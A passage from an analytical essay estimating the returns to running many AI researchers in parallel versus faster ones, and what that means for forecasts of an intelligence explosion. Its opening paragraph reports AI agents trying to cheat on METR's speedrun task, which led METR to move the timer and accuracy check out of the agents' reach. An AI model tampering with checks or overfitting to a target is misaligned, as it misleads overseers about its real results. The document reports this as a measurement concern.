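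More agents also means more chances that one of them finds a way to cheat. Agents tried to cheat in early versions of METR's task, so METR moved the timer and the accuracy check into files the agents couldn't edit. Some changes that still got through worked only because they were fitted closely to the exact target. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept. An experiment on λ needs the same review for groups of every size.

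Each group size would need more than one trial, because one lucky idea can decide the outcome of a run. Testing groups of 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents once each would take 85 agents and cost about $850,000 if each agent cost as much as METR's most expensive runs, though a less wasteful set-up should reduce that cost.

The resulting λ would apply to problems like the speedrun, where a full test takes less than two minutes and everyone is trying to improve the same number. Agents developing the largest AI models would spend more of their time waiting, because the most important tests can take weeks. But they could also divide their work among many more kinds of problem, such as collecting better data or making the finished model cheaper to run.

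## What do thought experiments and expert guesses add?

Nobody has yet measured λ for AI researchers, so forecasters also ask whether a given value has believable consequences. People who can't say whether λ is 0.4 or 0.7 may still have an opinion about whether one very fast engineer could replace a thousand ordinary ones.

### A thousand researchers or one at 16 times the speed

In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, a collection of informal posts, Greenblatt tried to estimate whether AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement without more computers. He assumed that the research labour behind language models doubles each year, and he counted each doubling as only a 1.6-fold gain in speed. That corresponds to an exponent of 0.7, which he took from an earlier model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. Davidson replied that his own median was now about 0.4, though he said there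 was little evidence to settle the number. He thought that Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, saw some evidence for values as low as 0.2.

Greenblatt found these values implausible and worked out what they would mean for 1,000 researchers and engineers of average skill at OpenAI. Since 1,000^0.4 is about 16, one of them working at 16 times normal speed would get as much done as all 1,000 at normal speed. With an exponent of 0.2, four times normal speed would be enough. The table also includes his eventual estimate, 0.55, and the 0.7 he started from.

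| λ | Speed at which 1 researcher matches 1,000 | Speed at which 100 researchers match 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 4 | × 1.6 |
| 0.4 | × 16 | × 2.5 |
| 0.55 | × 45 | × 3.5 |
| 0.7 | × 126 | × 5 |

But he found the last column reasonable, where 100 people at 2.5 times normal speed could match 1,000 at normal speed, so he called 0.4 quite plausible for changes near a company's present size. For the comparison with a single researcher, he put 0.4 at roughly the 15th percentile of the values he considered possible. His median was about 0.55 "at likely margins".

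Both reactions can be right, because the average exponent can be higher than the local one. If λ is 0.7 up to 100 researchers and 0.4 from there to 1,000, then 1,000 researchers match one person working at 63 times normal speed, which is an average exponent of 0.6. Greenblatt's objection therefore applies to 0.4 only when it is used as an average starting from one person. It doesn't rule out low statistical estimates such as Sequeira and Neves's average of 0.2, which come mostly from modest changes in existing research efforts.

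Greenblatt also pointed out that people may picture an exceptional researcher working alone, whereas λ compares people of equal quality. He thought it very slightly plausible that OpenAI's best researcher, working at 16 times normal speed, could compete with the whole company. If the best researcher gets three times as much done as an average one, this is equivalent to an average researcher working at 48 times normal speed. For someone who accepts the comparison, that implies a λ of 0.56 rather than 0.4.

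Later in the thread, Greenblatt said he had used λ only for the trade-off between parallel and serial work, and he suspected that Davidson's λ might also include the shortage of computing. That would remove their disagreement. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing would work 2.5 times more slowly, which implies a labour share, α, of about 0.6. If Davidson's 0.4 was λ × α, his λ alone would be 0.67, higher than Greenblatt's.

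However, Davidson and Greenblatt probably did disagree, judging by Davidson's own comment. He discussed the weight of computing separately, and he said that a lower λ would shrink the past growth in human research more than it would shrink the gains from better AI, because some of those gains come as speed. That reasoning works only if λ applies to the number of researchers and not to their speed, as it did for Greenblatt.

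Readers of the thread could easily be confused, though, because one calculation contained two different exponents for diminishing returns, and either could be taken for λ. In *All of deep's Comments + Replies*, a commenter called deep reworked the calculation and applied λ to the whole research input, including computing. But the labour figure in that input was Greenblatt's 1.6, which he had already reduced with his exponent of 0.7.

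### SlowCorp, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp

Greenblatt and Lifland compare three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, SlowCorp has fewer people and much less time, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff and 50 times its serial time. An H100-year is the work one Nvidia H100 chip does in a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
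| Staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above NormalCorp's median | A normal mix | All world-class |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |
| Chips per person at any moment | about 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose 200,000 AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. It would run 10 million chips for that year, or 50 per researcher. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves in its week. They argue that the step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should then also multiply progress by at least 10, and their best guess is 20.

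This argument assumes that gaining labour helps about as much as losing it hurts. To defend that assumption, they imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose researchers are only as good as our median. NormalCorp would look to those aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. If the aliens concluded that faster thinking would hardly help, they would be badly wrong, and we have no obvious reason to think our own speed is special. The argument also works in reverse, so anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do almost as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation.

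Adding staff is one place where the symmetry probably fails, because losses from parallel work grow with the workforce. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by comparing a fivefold increase in staff, up to 4,000 people, with a fiftyfold increase from there. The two increases are worth about the same if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second, since 5^0.7 is 3.1 and 50^0.3 is 3.2. The 0.3 reflects an allowance that they describe as fairly aggressive and for which they offer no measurement.

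They also concede that people lose much of a week to starting up and switching tasks, so a year may be worth more than 50 separate weeks. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp only gains more people like NormalCorp's best. Both points make the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp look larger than the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt and Lifland don't say how much of the twentyfold gain comes from numbers and how much from speed, but we can make a rough estimate using the formula that includes computing. At λ = 0.3, the extra staff are equivalent to a further 3.2-fold speed-up, which combines with the fiftyfold speed-up to give a factor of about 160. If we ignore quality, 160^α equals 20 when α is 0.59. Speed then multiplies progress by 10 and numbers by only 2. With the same α, raising λ to 0.6 would increase the contribution from numbers to a factor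 of 4 and the total to 40, while lowering λ to 0.1 would reduce the total to about 13. We can't infer λ from the guess of 20, because a different λ would give the same total if α or staff quality were also different.

Two of their assumptions make numbers and speed harder to separate. They count some of the AI researchers' better coordination as part of the fiftyfold speed, though coordination would normally raise λ. They also assume that somebody has already solved the problem of copies all having the same ideas.

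#### Objections from commenters

One commenter on the post thought a tenfold gain was more likely than a twentyfold one. Some steps take a fixed time, the difficulty of managing groups may grow faster than their number, and 1,000 AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. If each group finds one insight, 1,000 groups in this example find only 20 times as many different insights as one group, which implies a λ of about 0.43.

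Greenblatt replied that even with an exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers would be worth about a fivefold speed-up, on top of the fiftyfold speed-up already assumed. He chose 0.4 because it was about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and he believed it came from studies of software engineering. He relies on speed to defend a large total gain, so his reply gives no reason to think that the extra workers contribute much.

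Another commenter proposed settling the question with simple models of which discoveries depend on which. Suppose that 1,000 discoveries each take one researcher a month and form ten layers of 100, and that nobody can start a layer until the one before is complete. Ten researchers need 100 months and 100 researchers need ten, so λ is 1 over that range. If the same discoveries form 100 layers of ten, both groups need 100 months and λ is 0. Doubling each researcher's speed halves the time in either case.

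Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to looking at how far AI companies already divide their research and at what economists usually find. His doubt is reasonable, since nobody knows the shape of the real tree. But present practice shows only how many people can work at once today, and a tree wide enough for 4,000 researchers may be too narrow for 200,000.

A third commenter disputed the symmetry. SlowCorp would have about 625,000 chips for each researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary training run, because those take longer than a week. It would flounder mainly because its methods suit a company with far more people per chip. A SlowCorp that had always been short of labour would have automated more of its routine tests and designed training runs that finish in a day. The commenter was sure it would do much better than the first SlowCorp but had no idea how much better.

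Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore SlowCorp's trouble with spreading work over so many chips. They also note that research computing grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years while labour and computing both continued to matter. But the field had those 12 years to adapt. A company that suddenly acquired 200,000 fast researchers would have only 50 chips per researcher and methods designed for 2,500, so its first gains could fall short of 20 even if the symmetry holds in the long run.

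### Copying one talented engineer

A different thought experiment keeps speed fixed and copies a person. In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Davidson and a co-author replying to sceptics of runaway AI progress, one of the two imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented engineer at a leading AI company. A company that hires more engineers has to take less able ones, while every copy of Ava would be as good as the first. The copies would start with the same ideas and training, but they could retrain and think of new ideas. The paper's defender was therefore confident that total research effort would grow almost in proportion to the number of copies.

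The comparison with hiring doesn't show that λ is close to 1, because copies of Ava could do much better than recruits even if λ were well below 1. Suppose that 100 copies achieve 16 times as much as one Ava, and that 100 recruits achieve only 10 times as much. λ for the copies is then about 0.6.

The critic in the discussion accepted that a few copies of Ava might bring roughly proportional gains, but said that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory", with her blind spots in every department. One very fast Ava would also have those blind spots, so only the repetition of ideas among the copies lowers λ.

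The critic also doubted that five copies of ChatGPT would produce a research idea five times as good as one copy's. They probably wouldn't, but one copy working five times as long might not either. To learn about λ from this example, we would need to know whether five copies do worse than one copy running at five times the speed.

### What five AI researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed researchers about a scenario in which a company had 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company's computing power kept growing as it had in recent years, and running the copies didn't reduce the computing available for experiments. The researchers first estimated how much sooner they would have finished one of their own past projects that had lasted at least a month. They then estimated how soon the company would make the progress that would normally take 3,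 10 or 30 years, though some chose other periods.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 for 3 years of progress, × 2 to 2.5 for 10, × 3 for 30 |
| 2 | × 2 to 10 | × 3.3 for 5 years |
| 3 | × 8 to 11, perhaps far more | × 20 for 60 years |
| 4 | × 10 | × 10 for 3 years, × 2.5 to 3.3 for 10 |
| 5 | no figure | × 3 for 3 years, × 5 to 10 for 10 |

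Forethought summarises the overall estimates as a speed-up of between 2 and 20 times. Researcher 4 expected it to shrink over longer periods, while researchers 1 and 5 expected it to grow.

We can learn very little about λ from these answers, because the scenario changes numbers and speed together. In the formula with computing, the gain is 30^(α × (1 + λ)), so each answer fixes only the product in the exponent. A tenfold gain fits a λ of 0.13 if α is 0.6, and 0.69 if α is 0.4. If α is 0.5, as Forethought assumes, the gain is at least 5.5 times even if λ is 0. Researchers who expected a gain of 2 or 3 must have thought that computing matters more than Forethought assumes, or that something outside the formula would limit the gain.

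The interviewers could have learned about λ by asking separately about 30 copies at normal speed and one copy at 30 times normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland split their own estimate this way, into a factor of 7 for speed and 3 for numbers, which made it possible to calculate a λ of 0.56 from their figures.

One interview question, more directly related to λ than the others, asked how much would be gained by assigning people and computers to projects more efficiently. Researcher 5 expected a 5% speed-up of the whole project and researcher 1 expected 20%. Researcher 3 guessed a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, with a very wide range of possibilities. One interviewee thought AI workers might remove the conflicts of interest and communication problems that slow companies down, perhaps because many of them would be copies of the same model. Another warned that extra researchers might just make work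 for each other, such as code reviews.

Five interviewees are too few to give a reliable average, and the interviewers found them through professional contacts. Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviewees also had to imagine AI systems with exactly the same abilities as their colleagues, and one considered such systems highly unlikely.

### How far to trust the guesses

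Intuition is most useful as evidence against extreme values of λ. If λ were 0.1 across the whole range from 1 to 1,000 researchers, a thousand researchers would achieve no more than one person working at twice the normal speed, which few people who have worked in a large laboratory would believe. If λ were 1, one person with 1,000 years would get no further than 1,000 people with one year, even though the lone researcher could build on every earlier result. That also seems wrong for research in which each step depends on the last, but less clearly, because one person would lack the variety of a thousand people.

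Intuition is much less useful for choosing between 0.4 and 0.7. That requires judging whether one researcher would have to work at 16 times the normal speed or 126 times to match 1,000 colleagues, and nobody has seen a researcher work at either speed.

People tend to fill the gap with organisations they know. In another online discussion, a senior software developer doubted that nearly free junior staff working around the clock at ten times human speed would speed up research tenfold. The developer had never been the only technical lead of a team that did more than about five times as much as the developer could alone. Someone replied that a manager with vast amounts of fast labour could be much more demanding and have the juniors do more of the work of understanding the project. The developer's experience also reflects the limited attention of one human manager and the poor judgement of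 inexperienced staff, neither of which is part of λ.

Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence when they share assumptions and discuss them with each other, because they will tend to arrive at similar answers whether or not they are right. Greenblatt's 0.55 is almost the same as the 0.56 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures, but Lifland helped write the SlowCorp post, and AutomatedCorp's 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed are essentially the numbers in AI 2027.

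Even well-informed people can misjudge the effect of AI on research that is already under way. In 2026, Greenblatt wrote that he had been "seriously wrong" to expect AI to speed up AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, after a METR report put the figure at about 2. Greenblatt, who works at METR, cautioned that the public version is so heavily redacted that readers have to take it on trust that automation caused the speed-up. He had misjudged the total effect of AI rather than λ, but he follows these companies closely and their staff were already using the AI systems in question.

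## Should a fixed supply of computing run more AI researchers or faster ones?

Unlike a university with human physicists, a company that runs AI researchers on its own chips can come close to turning ten slow researchers into one fast one, because the same chips can generate text slowly for many agents or quickly for a few.

Suppose at first that the chips produce the same total amount of text however fast each agent runs. A company that can run 1,000 agents at normal speed could then run 100 at ten times that speed instead. In the basic formula, the 100 fast agents make 10^(1−λ) times as much progress as the 1,000, or 2.5 times as much at λ = 0.6. A single agent at 1,000 times normal speed would make 16 times as much. Whenever λ is below 1, fewer, faster agents make more progress because they do the same amount of work and lose less of it to duplication and coordination. In practice, though,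 running agents faster reduces the total amount of text the chips produce, and speed has a maximum.

### Why fast text costs more

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so the number of tokens it writes per second can't exceed the memory's reading speed divided by the model's size. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a phone that reads 77 GB a second from memory. With a 4 GB model, it can write at most about 19 tokens a second.

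A chip can read a parameter once and use it for many users at the same time. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula by which an Nvidia H100 chip can do the arithmetic for about 300 users in the time it takes to read the parameters once. Serving one user therefore takes as much chip time as serving 300. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares the choice between serving more users and serving each one faster to the choice between a bus, which is cheap per passenger, and a racing car.

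To make a model write faster than one chip's memory allows, a company has to split it among several chips, each of which reads only part of it. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in each layer, and the exchanges take longer with more chips. The table applies Erdil's simplified formula to Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters.

| H100 chips | Reading parameters, per token | Exchanging results, per token | Tokens per second |
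|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | about 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | about 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | about 160 |

The model's maximum speed is about 235 tokens a second, and adding chips beyond that point slows it down. Faster memory helps, but less than proportionally. Specialised chips from the company Groq read memory about 24 times as fast as an H100, but Erdil found that Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia chips.

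Communication between chips also explains why faster service means serving fewer users at once. The chips exchange more data when they serve more users, so serving fewer shortens the exchanges. But the chips then produce fewer tokens each time they read the model's parameters, so each token costs more. jianyuh (2026), in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)*, attributes the fast mode that Anthropic sells to this trade-off rather than to secret hardware.

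Fast service may carry a relatively smaller price premium for research agents than for other users, because agents often work with long texts. The chip has to read its stored data about each user's text separately, so serving more users at once doesn't spread the cost of that reading, and slow service loses some of its price advantage. Erdil calculates that for Mistral Large 2, with 100,000 tokens of text, this reading alone costs about $6 per million tokens written.

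Newer systems are faster than those using H100s. In *InferenceX Articles* (August 2026), SemiAnalysis reported 494 tokens a second for a single user of the Chinese model GLM-5 on eight Nvidia B200 chips, 1.9 times the best result with conventional software. If memory speed were the only limit, a compressed version of the model could write about 3,000 tokens a second, but the chips lose most of that potential to delays in starting and coordinating many small calculations. Kozyrakis concludes in *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) that hardware designs can easily exceed 2,000 tokens a second per user, but that 10,000 would need smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms. Claude Opus 4.6 normally writes about 65 tokens a second, according to Goedecke's *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, so 2,000 would be about 30 times as fast.

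### The break-even value of λ

Let s now be the speed-up that fast service offers, and let q be the factor by which it raises the price per token. A fast agent writes s times as many tokens an hour and each costs q times as much, so the agent costs s × q times as much to run. The same budget therefore pays for s × q times as many agents at normal speed. Speed is the better purchase if s is greater than (s × q)^λ, which means

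λ < ln s ÷ ln(s × q)

Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 4.6 launched at 2.5 times the speed and six times the price per token, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. A fast agent therefore costs 15 times as much per hour as a normal one, and the break-even value of λ is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 15, or about 0.34. A company that can afford 150 normal agents can run ten fast ones instead. At λ = 0.6, the 150 normal agents make twice as much progress as the ten fast ones. At λ = 0.2, the ten fast agents make about 45% more.

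Like the exchange rate, the break-even doesn't depend on the labour share, α. If faster researchers need no extra computing to do the same work, q and the break-even are both 1, which matches the earlier result.

### What companies charge for speed

Several AI companies published fast-mode prices in 2026. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's *Fast mode* lists $50 per million tokens written, twice the standard $25 quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists $40, twice the standard $20 given in CloudPrice's *GPT-6 Astra*. The prices for Claude Opus 5 come from eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* and are for tokens read. Accounts of GPT-6 Astra agree that fast mode doubles the price, but Yotta Labs (2026) says it is up to twice as fast and MindStudio says about 2.5 times.

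| Model | Advertised speed-up | Price multiple | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 6 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.5 | 2 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 to 2.5 | 2 | 0.50 to 0.57 |

Most of these speed-ups are maximums. If the true speed-up at double the price were 1.8, the break-even would be 0.46. The break-even also depends on which service fast mode is compared with. eesel AI's *GPT-6 Astra pricing* lists a slower service at half the standard price, so fast mode costs four times as much per token as that service. If the slower service generated text at the standard speed once it had started, the break-even for a 2.5-fold speed-up would be 0.40, and it would be higher if the service generated text more slowly.

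List prices are a poor guide to costs. Willison (2026) noted in *7th February 2026* that Anthropic halved the price of its new fast mode until 16 February. The break-even was 0.45 during the discount and 0.34 afterwards, though the service hadn't changed. Opus 4.8 later offered the same speed-up for a third of the original fast price. Anthropic may have found a cheaper way to run the model, accepted a smaller profit, or both.

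We can't infer λ for research from customers' choices either. Erdil found that the speeds on sale in 2024 were consistent with customers maximising speed³ ÷ price. Someone who wants the most research progress for a fixed budget would maximise speed^((1−λ)/λ) ÷ price, and the two rules agree when λ is 0.25. But many of those customers were probably waiting for an answer on a screen, and such people will pay for speed even when they have no team of researchers to speed up. Anthropic recommends standard mode for long autonomous tasks, where speed matters less, though a company racing to develop better AI would care how long such tasks take.

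### What speed costs the company itself

A company that runs its own models needs more chip time to run them faster. SemiAnalysis measured one system at different settings. Raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second. At the faster setting, an agent produces tokens about 10 times as fast and each token takes about 30 times as much chip time. Each agent therefore uses about 300 times as much computing, which puts the break-even at 0.41.

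That figure compares two extremes, and the best setting usually lies between them. At the slow end, extra speed can add nothing to the cost per token. An H100 that serves 300 users takes half as long over each token as one that serves 600, and in Erdil's simplest model the cost per token is the same, so the break-even is 1. For faster settings, Erdil discusses an argument by Jacob Steinhardt that each doubling of the cost per token should allow four times the speed, because chips can divide the underlying calculations along three dimensions. That gives a break-even of ln 4 ÷ ln 8, or two thirds, but the argument ignores communication delays. Because of those delays, each further gain in speed costs more, until at the maximum speed extra spending gains nothing and the break-even is 0. A company should increase speed until the break-even for a small further increase equals its own λ.

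Better software can move that point. The record speed for GLM-5 came from TileRT, a program that runs the whole model as one continuous calculation instead of thousands of separate ones. With longer texts, it wrote 340 tokens a second for its user and processed 160 per chip. A conventional system on newer chips wrote 154 per user and processed 240 per chip. If we treat the two kinds of chip as equally expensive, the break-even between these settings is 0.66. But TileRT can serve only one request at a time on each eight-chip server, and SemiAnalysis notes that adapting it to a new model takes a lot of engineering.

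As a company grows, it should probably shift towards faster agents. If λ is 0.7 for a group of 100 agents and the break-even value is 0.57, the group would do better with more agents. Greenblatt and Lifland's λ of 0.3 for growth to 200,000 workers is below that break-even, so a company of that size would do better with fewer, faster agents.

### Problems that need steps in sequence

The break-even formula assumes that enough extra agents can make up for any loss of speed. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue that this is false for some kinds of computation. They hypothesise that progress on many problems in reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computing.

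One of their examples is a ball bouncing around a box. A computer can use a formula to find the ball's position after ten seconds without working through each bounce. With five balls, each collision depends on the earlier ones, so the computer has to follow the collisions in order, however many processors it has.

The formal definition uses networks of simple logic gates, in which the number of layers is the number of steps in sequence and the width is how much the network can do at once. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved by networks whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and whose number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Any other problem is "inherently serial". The hypothesis depends on an unproved conjecture that some problems computers can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial, though Liu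 and colleagues say that essentially everyone in the field believes the conjecture.

Parallel work can in principle replace sequential steps, but it takes an enormous number of workers. Suppose a calculation has 20 yes-or-no intermediate results. About a million workers could each assume a different set of results and check all the steps at once, and one of them would be right. With 40 intermediate results, it would take about a trillion workers. In the basic formula, by contrast, doubling the speed takes the same multiple of workers however long the chain of steps is.

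Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Aggarwal and Welleck. On mathematics tests, a model that reasoned at length did better than one that used the same total number of tokens to make several shorter attempts and take a majority vote. This is similar to comparing one researcher who has more time with several who have less, so the result suggests a λ below 1 for such tests. But voting is a crude way to combine people's work, and a team that shared its intermediate results might do better.

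The hypothesis applies to research only in part. It concerns exact answers to the hardest cases of a problem, while researchers can often use an approximation or ask an easier question. Liu and colleagues point out that predicting a room's temperature and pressure doesn't require following every particle in it. An inherently serial problem can also involve a lot of parallel work. A simulation of a million balls has to compute each moment in order, but a thousand processors can divide up the balls within each moment. And a field can work on many serial problems at once. The hypothesis therefore supports the idea of a critical path, but we can't infer from it how long that path is or what λ is for a whole field.

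### Waiting and smarter models

The break-even falls when agents have to wait for experiments. If waiting takes up 20% of a project's original time, thinking 2.5 times as fast speeds up the project only 1.9 times. An agent writes no tokens while it waits, so its running cost also rises by less. We can therefore replace s with the speed-up of the whole project. At double the price per token, the break-even falls from 0.57 with no waiting to 0.49 with 20% waiting and 0.34 with 50%. Experiments may also need the same chips as the agents, so the company would have to decide how to divide its computing between thinking and experiments.

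The company could also use its chips to run a smarter model rather than more or faster agents. OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, about 15 times as many as GPT-5.3-Codex, but which Goedecke describes as notably less capable. The break-even formula doesn't apply to choices between speed and capability, because it assumes that fast and slow agents are equally able.

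Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters. A model four times as large is then half as fast, and each token takes four times as much arithmetic. If chip time is proportional to arithmetic, the same chips can run half as many agents, each at half the speed. At λ = 0.6, this cuts progress to a third, so the larger model is worth running only if its agents get at least three times as much done with each token. That is hard to achieve on routine work, but the larger model may easily do it on a problem that the smaller one can't solve at any speed.

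## How much do forecasts of AI progress depend on this number?

Most forecasters who give λ a value choose one between 0.55 and 0.75. Some leave it out, which they can do because the record of past research may show whether automated research would keep accelerating, even if λ is unknown. But λ still affects the size of the first jump in progress and how quickly progress would speed up or slow down afterwards.

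### The values in use

Greenblatt took his exponent from Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff, which set λ to 0.7. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (March 2025) uses the returns to research, r, and doesn't set λ. Forethought's second paper on the subject, published that August, gives a value for λ.

| Forecast | λ | Where it comes from | What it applies to |
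|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | 0.7 | Davidson later preferred about 0.4 and saw little evidence either way | Researchers working in parallel |
| Forethought, March 2025 | none | The paper estimates r instead | – |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025 | 0.75 | A value that Bloom and colleagues use | Research effort in the whole economy |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | about 0.56, by implication | Their own estimates, partly from a poll | AI researchers at one company |
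| Forethought, August 2025 | 0.6 | Its median estimate | All research input in the simulations, but only the number of researchers in the first jump |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026 | none | λ cancels out of the main result | All research input |

None of these values is a measurement of how AI researchers work in parallel. MacAskill and Moorhouse call theirs conservative and concede that, in economy-wide data, λ is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of research. Forethought's simulations allow for a wide range. They draw p, which is λ multiplied by the labour share, α, from between 0.15 and 0.6. If α is 0.5, λ ranges from 0.3 to 1.2.

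### The first jump in progress

In Forethought's example, 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, multiply the rate of software progress by 30^(α × λ) × 30^α. With α at 0.5, the total depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Gain from numbers | Gain from speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | × 1.4 | × 5.5 | × 8 |
| 0.4 | × 2.0 | × 5.5 | × 11 |
| 0.6 | × 2.8 | × 5.5 | × 15 |
| 1 | × 5.5 | × 5.5 | × 30 |

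Lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.2 roughly halves the expected jump, a modest difference given how uncertain the rest of the calculation is. Keeping λ at 0.6 and raising α from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the total from 5 to 45.

Forethought uses other estimates besides this formula. Its interviews with AI researchers suggest a gain of 10 when the researchers estimate the total directly and 28 when they estimate each source of the gain separately. A calculation from Kokotajlo and Lifland's poll gives 21. Forethought still chooses a median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because less capable AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. The formula happens to give 8 when λ is about 0.22. Someone who used Forethought's median and also lowered λ because 15 seemed too high would therefore be correcting for the same doubt twice.

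### Why history can settle the direction without λ

After the first jump, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how many more researchers it takes to keep up the pace after each improvement.

Suppose that software kept doubling every six months only because the number of researchers grew 1.78-fold with each doubling. If the researchers are now software themselves, each doubling supplies twice as many of them, which is more than the 1.78-fold increase required, so the next doubling comes sooner. As with computer chips, we can't tell from a steady record how much of the 1.78 comes from growing difficulty and how much from duplication, but the forecast doesn't depend on the split, because AI researchers would face the same combination as the human researchers did.

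A 1.78-fold increase for each doubling of software means that r is 1.2, Forethought's median. Since r = λ × α ÷ β, anyone who lowers λ while keeping r at 1.2 must also lower the difficulty exponent, β. With α at 0.5, β is 0.25 if λ is 0.6 and 0.17 if λ is 0.4. Forethought writes the result as a formula for how long each doubling of software takes compared with the one before:

next doubling time ÷ current doubling time = 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), where p = λ × α

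If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, whatever the value of λ. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The value of λ only changes by how much. The table shows how many months ten doublings take, which is about a thousandfold improvement, if the first takes one month, α is 0.5 and r stays constant:

| λ | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 2.5 |
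|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| 0.6 | 15.4 | 10 | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 21.3 | 10 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

A low λ therefore makes both an explosion and a slowdown more gradual. When r is below 1, the AI workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of the problems. For a given r, a lower λ implies that the problems are getting harder more slowly, so progress slows less.

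Examples in Forethought's March paper show how much p can matter. They start with a doubling time of one month and, according to Forethought, leave out stepping on toes. Their doubling times match the later formula with p set at 1. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and software would become infinitely good after about 81 days if nothing else intervened. With p at the later median of 0.3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, and software would reach that point after about 230 days. If r is 0.7, the March paper has five doublings in 300 days, whereas a p of 0.3 would allow more than seven.

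These comparisons use the same first doubling time for every value of λ, but a low λ also makes the first jump smaller. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months, where a doubling is as useful as having twice as many copies. Using the formula for the first jump and keeping r at 1.2, ten doublings after automation take 3.7 months at λ = 0.2, 1.7 months at λ = 0.6 and 0.8 months at λ = 1. Most of the difference comes from the first jump, because progress accelerates only slowly when r is 1.2.

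Forethought's simulations leave out part of this effect. They draw the first jump from the same range, 2 to 32, whether p is high or low, so a run can combine severe losses from parallel work with a very large gain from adding researchers. In 57% of the runs, AI advances by at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18% it advances by at least ten. Linking the first jump to λ would probably make the results more varied, since a low λ would then slow progress through a smaller first jump as well as through losses from parallel work.

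The simulations also lower r as software improves, until r reaches 0 at the limit of what software can do on a fixed stock of computers. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after software has gone through a sixth of the doublings between its starting level and the limit, and progress is fastest at that point. λ affects how soon software reaches this point, but not how good the software is by then.

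*Efficiency vs Capability* reaches a similar result with a different model. Its equation for AI progress includes λ, but λ cancels out of the test for an explosion, which uses only observable growth rates. The paper estimates that AI efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty about how fast efficiency is growing accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Measuring λ precisely would not reduce that uncertainty, but it would help predict how fast an explosion would be.

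### When λ does affect the outcome

The argument from history works only if the forecaster estimates r directly from the historical record. If the forecaster estimates β in some other way, or assumes it, then the value of λ can determine whether progress accelerates.

The March paper has a simple example of this kind, in which AI researchers each write one paper a month. One researcher takes two months to write the two papers needed to double efficiency, after which the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, progress becomes infinite after eight months.

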